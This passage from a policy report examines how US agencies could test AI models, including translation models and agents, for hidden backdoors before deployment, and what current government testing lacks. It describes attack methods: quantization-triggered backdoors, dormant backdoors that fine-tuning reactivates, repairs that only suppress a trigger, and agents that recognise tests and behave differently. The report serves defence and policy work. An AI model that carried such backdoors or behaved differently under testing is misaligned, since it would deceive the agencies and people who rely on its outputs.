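where the cosine is 1 when h points exactly away from h₀. On three models, this reduced attack success from between 93% and 99% to about 1%, while seven rival methods left it between 13% and 60%. The repaired models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

These are the best figures for language models so far, but they need confirmation. Rachapudi and colleagues do little to explain why forgetting science questions should remove a backdoor. They did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it, or try to reactivate the backdoors afterwards. Their text and results table also give different sizes for two of the models, which had either about 1 billion parameters or 7 to 8 billion.

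### How a repair can hide a fault

Some unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the attacker's chosen answer less likely when the trigger is present. In a classifier, lowering the probability of one label raises the total probability of the others, but the correct label may not become the most likely. If the drone classifier labels marked tanks as buses, unlearning may make it label them as trucks instead. The attack success rate for "bus" would then fall to zero even though the classifier still fails to recognize the tanks.

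*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this trigger shifting. In one comparison, a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative had a backdoor that made it label negative reviews as positive. After the best rival repair, which trains the model to avoid the triggered answers, the trigger flipped only 6% of negative reviews, so the repair appeared to have worked. But the model labelled only 67% of all triggered reviews correctly, compared with 79% for a model retrained from scratch on clean data. If half the test reviews were positive, the repaired model must have labelled about 60% of the triggered positive reviews as negative. The result varied a lot between three runs, but the usual measure, which counts only the negative reviews flipped to positive, would have missed the problem in all of them.

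The team's own method trains the model to give the same answer with and without the suspected trigger. It matched the retrained model's 79% in this case and did best in 30 of 45 settings. In one of those 30, however, it fell 32 percentage points short of the retrained model. A tester should therefore put the trigger into inputs of every class, count all the wrong answers, and compare the total with a clean model's.

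A repair can also leave a backdoor inactive but easy to restore. Min and colleagues retrained repaired image classifiers for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. Two of the best repairs had brought attack success close to zero, but the retraining raised it to about 82% and 85% on average. Clean models given the same training did not learn the backdoor. The researchers also reactivated the backdoor without changing the weights, by making small changes to the images.

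An agency can use the same method to check a repair before relying on it. The tester plants a backdoor in a copy of the model, repairs that copy, and then briefly retrains both it and a clean copy on a few triggered examples. If the repaired copy relearns the backdoor much faster than the clean copy learns it, the repair only suppressed the backdoor.

### Limiting the harm from a missed backdoor

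Reese and colleagues conclude that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining checks on data and provenance with filters, monitoring and ordinary cybersecurity. Most of these measures work even if nobody knows the trigger, because they limit what the system can do regardless of the model's output.

The first step is to narrow the AI's permissions. If the agent on the classified network only summarises reports, its account should be able to read the report folder and nothing else. Then, even if the model has a backdoor, it can't copy a password file. The operating system has to enforce the limit, since a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in its prompt.

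Comparing the model's output with output from another developer's model works best when the two models share little training data. If both developers collected the same poisoned web pages, the models may make the same mistake.

Some actions, such as deleting records, sending files outside the network or using a weapon, should wait for a person to confirm them. The person needs to see the actual command or the original image, because a hijacked agent may describe a harmful action as harmless. Confirmation works only if requests are rare. At 30 seconds each, 500 requests a day would take over four hours, and staff would probably start approving them unread.

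The agency should log inputs, outputs, tool calls and the model version on a separate system that the agent can't alter, so that analysts who discover one false translation can look for others.

To revert the system, the agency needs an earlier approved model and copies of the files that the system can change. It has to keep those copies for longer than it might take to notice a problem. If a backdoor corrupts a few records a week and nobody notices for three months, 30 days of backups won't include clean copies of the records corrupted in the first two months. Nothing can reverse a leak or an air strike, so the agency has to rely on limiting the system's permissions and requiring confirmation before it acts.

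### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model in one system. The table lists the changes that should prompt a new test.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New weights from the supplier | Everything, as for a new model |
| Fine-tuning or merging | Accuracy, attacks, refusals and the backdoor search, on the final weights |
| Compression | The same tests, on the compressed file |
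| A new tool or permission for an agent | Prompt injection for each harmful action it allows; triggers that depend on the tool |
| New documents, a new language or a new sensor | Accuracy and attacks on the new inputs; poisoned records |

Whether harmless fine-tuning activates a dormant backdoor can depend on the data. In *All-in-One* (2026), fine-tuning a tampered 8-billion-parameter language model on Wikipedia text activated its backdoor 93% of the time within 100 steps. With programming examples, the rate peaked at 14% and fell to zero by step 400. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a similar attack on image models, in which the attacker suppresses the backdoor before publishing the model and the user's fine-tuning restores it. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training even without an attacker.

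Compression, or quantization, rounds each weight so that the model runs on smaller computers:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

where w is the original weight and s the size of the rounding step. With s = 0.1, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can exploit this by first training a malicious model and working out the range within which each weight rounds to the same value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well without letting any weight leave its range. The full-precision model passes its tests, but rounding turns it back into the malicious one.

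In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors triggered by compression in two open translation models, using invented military messages in English and Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friend and enemy in the tests. After compression, they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. Real messages vary more than these did, so the rate might be lower in practice. The attack survived some compression methods but not others, so a test of one 8-bit or 4-bit version doesn't cover another.

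Cloud models pose a special problem because the supplier can change the weights, filters or hidden instructions without touching the agency's computers. The agency has no model file to hash, and the same product name may cover several versions. Sending the model a fixed set of questions every day and comparing the answers would reveal many ordinary updates, but almost certainly not a new backdoor with a rare trigger.

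If the supplier updates the model every month and a full test takes six weeks, each version will be replaced before the agency finishes testing it. The most reliable way to meet NSPM-11's rule against unapproved changes is to have the supplier install a fixed version on servers that the agency controls. If the supplier refuses, the official should limit the model to work where a sudden change would do little harm.

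### A worked decision on a translation model

In this invented case, an intelligence agency wants to run an open-weight translation model on its isolated network. It intercepts 5,000 messages a day, and its human translators can read 500. The threat statement describes a foreign service that poisons public text so that the model translates "attack" as "exercise" when a message contains a rare phrase or has an angry tone. The testers have the weights, but not the training data or logs. The agency will compress the model's weights to 8 bits each, so the testers use the compressed version.

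The model preserves the meaning of a threat in 99% of ordinary messages but only 94% of messages with slang and deliberate misspellings, which is a confirmed vulnerability. The backdoor search finds nothing. To measure what the search can detect, the testers run it on 60 copies of the model with planted backdoors and 60 clean copies.

They also compare the model's translations with those of a second model from an unrelated developer. The comparison catches the false translation in 285 of 300 messages that set off a planted backdoor. About 400 messages a day contain a word from the agency's list of threats, and the two models disagree on 3% of these, so the translators have 12 extra messages a day to check.

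Rejecting the model would leave 4,500 messages a day unread, and the agency could miss more warnings that way than through the model's errors. Further training on slang might fix the vulnerability, but the testers would have to start again with the new weights. With no backdoor found, a precautionary repair would cause the same delay for an uncertain benefit. The official therefore restricts the model's use and accepts the remaining risk:

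> The agency may use this model for six months to choose which messages its translators read first. Nobody may act on a machine translation until a translator has read the original. Translators must also read every message on which this model and a second model disagree about a threat, and 50 others chosen at random each day. This decision covers only the 8-bit file whose hash is in the attached record. The testers had its weights but not its training data or logs, and could not check who had changed the model before its release. They measured its accuracy on ordinary and altered messages and searched for two kinds of backdoor. In trials, the search found 24 of 30 planted backdoors triggered by a rare phrase (80%; 95% confidence interval 61% to 92%) and 6 of 30 triggered by an angry tone (20%; 8% to 39%). It wrongly flagged 3 of 60 clean models, and did not flag this one. The true share of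 backdoored models is unknown, but if one model in ten had a rare-phrase backdoor, about 2% of those that passed this search would still have one. For an angry-tone backdoor, it would be about 9%. The model loses the meaning of about 6% of threats written in slang or with deliberate misspellings, and the second model may make the same errors. It is also unknown whether both models learned from the same poisoned text, whether other kinds of trigger exist, and whether an attacker designed a backdoor to evade this search. The model may not have network access or tools, and the agency must keep its inputs and outputs for two years. New weights, fine-tuning, a different compression method or a new language will end this authorization until the testers have repeated their work. If translators find two false translations of a threat that share a phrase or a tone, the agency must stop using the model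 the same day and return to human translation.

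## Where government testing falls short

In the translation example, the official could approve the model because the testers had its weights and had measured how well their backdoor search worked on 120 practice models. It is unconfirmed whether any US agency has tested a frontier model this way before using it. Published government tests mostly measure what a model can do and how easily hostile text can misdirect it.

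### The testing bodies and their capacity

CAISI coordinates the government's testing of commercial models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed four kinds of test that CAISI runs: tests of general ability in areas such as programming and mathematics, tests of abilities that could help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, quick evaluations of new Chinese models, and attacks on agents. CAISI also chairs Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a task force with members from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The members help with evaluations and pass the findings to national security agencies.

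CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which allow testing before release and in classified environments. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

The centre is small for this job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would pay for two or three contracts the size of the one BAE Systems won under DARPA's SABER programme. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre. The centre has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation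 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work uses the old name.

The NSA's AI centre works more on protecting models than on evaluating them. Under NSPM-11, it can help AI companies vet their staff, which might make it harder for an insider to plant a backdoor. Its published supply-chain guidance covers checks on files and data but doesn't give a method for finding a hidden trigger in a trained model.

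The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, supplies test software and leads the team writing the Department's assessment framework. It is unconfirmed whether the office has published the results of a backdoor search on any model in service. It must also speed up AI adoption, and Defense Secretary Hegseth has told it to report monthly on how fast its main AI projects deploy. A tester there who holds back a model for another month therefore makes the office's reported figures worse.

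A fourth body, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His reasons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025), were that he expected to save $300 million a year and that an internal review had identified redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

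The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some of the remaining staff now oversee programmes outside their expertise. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which the Department uses for rapid prototyping and fielding. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests.

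GAO reviewed weapons in general, so its findings are only indirect evidence about AI. But if the Department bought the drone classifier through the middle-tier route, the classifier could easily reach troops without an independent review of its tests. GAO also asked whether DOT&E needs more secure workspace for classified programmes. Testing an agent on a classified network requires such workspace. It is unconfirmed whether GAO or any inspector general has audited how agencies test AI for backdoors.

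### Few tests for hidden behaviour

The White House's AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI look for possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. None of the four kinds of test in NIST's presentation searches for a hidden trigger. CAISI's agent tests come closest, but they measure whether a model follows malicious instructions in a document, and a backdoored model could ignore all such instructions until its trigger appeared.

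More recent guidance has a similar focus. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which the centre released for comment on 24 November, is about uplift, the extra ability people gain from using AI. Uplift is very important for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it is irrelevant to whether the translation model will change "attack" to "exercise".

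NIST gained experience with backdoors through the TrojAI programme, though very little of it involved large language models. Anthropic has audited a frontier model with a planted secret, but it is unconfirmed whether any government body has done the same.

Without such exercises, an official can't calculate how much a clean result lowers the odds of a backdoor. Nobody has published a detection rate or a false positive rate for a government search of a frontier model, so the official would have to guess both or borrow them from tests on much smaller models.

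### Access by consent

CAISI's agreements waive the developers' terms of service, so the centre's staff can attack a model through its interface without breaking a contract. It is unconfirmed whether the agreements also cover weights, training data or training logs, which testers need far more when searching for backdoors than when testing capabilities.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. This helps CAISI measure dangerous abilities, because refusals can mask what a model can do. But if the developer removed the safeguards by further training, the test version has different weights from the one an agency will run, so a clean result from a backdoor search of the first may not apply to the second. A dishonest developer could also give CAISI a version without the backdoor. The search therefore has to cover the exact file that the agency will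 deploy.

The June 2026 executive order doesn't fill this gap. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers may choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement applies to "covered frontier models", which the NSA director designates after a classified assessment of their hacking ability. A specialised translation model with a hidden loyalty but no hacking ability would fall outside it. The section also expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

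In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Federation of American Scientists, a policy institute, wants stronger arrangements. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or give to firms of their choice. That is an overstatement, given CAISI's 40 evaluations, but CAISI also depends on companies agreeing to take part.

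### Results that outsiders can't check

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, although it still issued general guidance such as the uplift draft.

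The voluntary framework under the executive order is secret too. The White House finished it in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Democrats were still asking about it on 6 October, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

Objections have come from both parties. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish as much as possible. He cites the centre's work on DeepSeek, which helped businesses avoid insecure models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also accepts that the NSA has a role and that state actors might poison training data.

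Some results have to stay secret because they would help an attacker. But a government body could publish how many planted backdoors its search found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged, without naming the deployed model or describing the triggers. TrojAI's final report did this for thousands of models. A contractor or another agency could use these error rates to judge how much to trust a passing result.

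Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. According to ABC News, two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result.

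### Problems that DARPA lists as unsolved

Better access and more staff would not be enough, because some of the tests that agencies need don't exist yet. The AI Forge research agenda of June 2026 lists many of these gaps. To write it, DARPA and its partners drew on a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, so it reflects what both buyers and suppliers find difficult.

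The agenda describes guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training sets as "likely intractable" and calls instead for research on limiting how much poisoned data can influence a model. For example, an agency could divide its training photographs into 101 separate parts, train a small image classifier on each and let the classifiers vote. Each poisoned photograph is in only one part, so 20 of them can corrupt at most 20 classifiers. If 75 vote "tank" and 26 vote "bus", changing 20 votes still leaves "tank" ahead by 55 to 46. But each classifier learns from about 1% of the data and will probably be less accurate, and nobody could afford to train 101 frontier language models this way.

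DARPA also wants behaviour tests that can detect a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the poisoned data. An official would want something close to this before signing an authorization to operate. The agencies writing the standard test methods that NSPM-11 requires would have struggled to find a reliable test of this kind in existing research.

Another open problem is that, according to the agenda, current benchmarks for agents don't credibly predict real-world performance, and capable agents can learn to recognise a test and behave differently. DARPA proposes tests that disturb the agent's surroundings while it works. For example, a tester might withdraw a tool from the agent on the classified network halfway through a task. This could activate a backdoor that a fixed list of questions would miss, but only if the tester happens to make the change that triggers it.

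The agenda calls for better records of where a system's parts came from, because AI agents now write code, generate training data and fine-tune other models. It also suggests "diff testing", which compares the behaviour of two versions of a model. This would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Systems that keep learning after deployment are even harder to test. DARPA holds that their military benefits outweigh the risks, and asks for ways to distinguish harmless changes in the incoming data from deliberate poisoning. Current practice doesn't suit such systems. The authorization in the translation example covers one file with one hash, so a model that learned from each day's messages would lose its approval after the first update. An official would instead need to approve the learning process, with limits on what it may change, and no one knows how to test that adequately.

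### The dispute over speed

Hegseth argued for fast fielding in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, issued under the department's newer name (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum requires the CDAO to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this speed a "primary procurement criterion". Hegseth argues that the US is in a race, that troops can't work with models that are months or years old, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model follows its users' intentions.

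The White House adds in NSPM-11 that past bureaucracy left the government dependent on single suppliers. Having several suppliers also helps security, because an agency with four approved models can drop one on a weak suspicion. Newer models may also resist hostile text better than the ones they replace, so a long delay could leave a weaker model in use. But an agency can't count on this, because more capable models aren't consistently more robust.

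Critics worry about what the Department will give up for speed. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes authorizations to operate and "test and evaluation". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he called such barriers operational risks and promised to blow them up. His memorandum creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

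That limit wouldn't protect a requirement to search for backdoors. The 2026 defence authorization act doesn't explicitly include one, so if the Department added it to its own rules, the board could waive it. The board presumably couldn't waive NSPM-11's general duty to test, because that duty comes from a presidential order.

Section 1513 of the act requires a balance between security and delay. Basumallik and colleagues, who work at a legal research institute, contrast this with the memorandum and fear that the Department has already decided in favour of speed. The unclassified memorandum gives their fear some support, because it orders benchmarks for a model's "objectivity" within 90 days, as another primary criterion for buying, but nothing similar for robustness or backdoors.

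Supporters of NSPM-11 reply that it demands both speed and testing. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, takes this view but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who co-wrote the analysis, finds more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits and doubts whether people will trust this administration to carry out the safeguards.

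In a similar dispute over the cuts to DOT&E, Hegseth called some of the office's work redundant, and the armed services do have their own test organisations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* quotes William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, as responding, "You need to keep people honest." He thinks an independent office has to check the test plans because those who built or manage a system may cut corners. DOT&E's acting director, Carroll Quade, writes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office continued to ensure adequate testing, but the cuts applied for only the last four months of the year covered.

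The critics have the stronger case on testing capacity. To deploy models faster with the same level of assurance, a department needs more testers or better tools. The Department has cut the staff of its independent test office by three-quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the "rigorous" measures promised in NSPM-11.

### Whether the tests fit into 30 days

Suppose the agency on the classified network wants to replace its agent's model with a new release. It already has the weights, a simulated copy of the network, ten suitable machines and a trained team. The durations below are rough assumptions, except the three weeks for human attackers, which comes from the 2026 prompt-injection competition.

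| Task | Basis | Days |
|---|---|---|
| File and signature checks | One analyst | 1 |
| Automated prompt injection | Ten harmful actions, 30,000 runs each, two minutes a run, 100 runs at a time | 4 |
| Human attackers | Length of the 2026 competition | 21 |
| Backdoor search | Eight hours to make each of 120 practice copies, four hours to scan each of 121 models | 6 |
| Investigation of alarms | One team | 7 |
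| Report and decision | Assessor and authorising official | 7 |

Done one after another, these tasks take 46 days. If the automated tests and the investigation run while the human attackers work, the total falls to 29 days. The testers can then meet the 30-day target with one day to spare if nothing goes wrong. But if they find a serious fault on day 20 and the supplier sends new weights, they have to start again and can't finish before day 49.

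The schedule is optimistic. Making practice copies of a frontier model may take much more computing power than ten machines can provide, and the supplier may not release the weights on the first day. Systems with cameras or other sensors also need field tests, and SABER's exercises run for 24 months. The agency also has more than one model to test. If four suppliers each release a new model every two months, the agency would have 24 to examine each year and would need two full teams working all the time.

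Early access could help. A developer that gave the government access 30 days before release would roughly double the time available, as long as it let the agency search for backdoors and not only measure hacking ability.

An official can also approve a model in stages. Hegseth wants to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models, and many will use them to draft routine documents. File checks and the automated tests could support approval for that use well within 30 days, if the model has no tools and no access to sensitive files. The same memorandum calls for agents that assist with everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Applying the 30-day target to those agents would mean accepting a serious risk to save fairly little time.

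### Proposed remedies

New research is the slowest remedy. IAPS wants the government's advanced research agencies to hire three programme managers, for detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems in use. AI Forge already covers part of this through universities. DARPA argues that companies won't do the work on their own because it has no immediate commercial payoff, which seems right for problems like poisoned battlefield data. But TrojAI took about six years to produce its final report, which is too long for an official who has to approve a model in 2027.

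Public testing tools might be ready sooner. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, calls for standard public tools with built-in checks of formal reasoning (Taylor 2026, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Formal checks work well for mathematics because a theorem states exactly what has to be true. Nobody can write an equally exact statement of what it means to translate a message faithfully, so formal checks would help more with the code around a model than with the model itself. Public tools also let attackers practise against them. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the software while keeping the test scenarios and practice models secret, much as TrojAI did.

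Mandatory reporting by contractors, as Senators Banks and Gillibrand propose, would help testers, but a company could avoid having to report serious vulnerabilities by never looking for them. Congress could correct this by requiring contractors to list their searches, including those that found nothing. IAPS prefers a voluntary centre in the Department of Homeland Security where companies and agencies would exchange warnings. Companies might speak more freely there, but those with the most to hide could choose not to take part.

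Congress could also require notice of waived tests. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the Department must tell the defence committees within 30 days of waiving its directive on autonomous weapons, and explain why. A similar rule for the Barrier Removal Board would cost almost nothing, wouldn't slow any deployment, and would at least let Congress see which security tests the Department had decided to skip.

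The national AI test range in NSPM-11 has wider support. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the memorandum and listed the range among its useful steps (Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). Nguyen wants Congress to pay for independent evaluation and write the assurance measures into law. A range could keep simulated networks, practice models and isolated machines ready for any agency to use, which would supply much of what agencies need to have in place to meet the 29-day schedule. It would also give suppliers one secure place to bring their model weights. Congress still has to fund the range, and if it lacked enough skilled testers or the suppliers' cooperation, it would cost a lot and get little use.

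Government-led poisoning exercises would do the most to fill the gap in evidence, and they can start with existing methods. IAPS proposes that intelligence agencies attack the infrastructure of AI companies while private security firms try to poison frontier models. The firms shouldn't put poisoned data on the public web, where other developers might collect it. It would be safer for a developer to train isolated copies of a model on the attacking team's data, then ask a second team to distinguish them from clean copies.

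Such an exercise needs more than a handful of models. If the second team catches eight backdoors out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much help in making a decision. The government could afford to repeat poisoning during fine-tuning dozens of times, but it could afford only a few trials of poisoning during pre-training, the attack an outsider would find easiest to attempt. Developers would also have to agree to take part, and may not want the results published. The Department could make participation a condition of its largest contracts, as it already does with speed of delivery.
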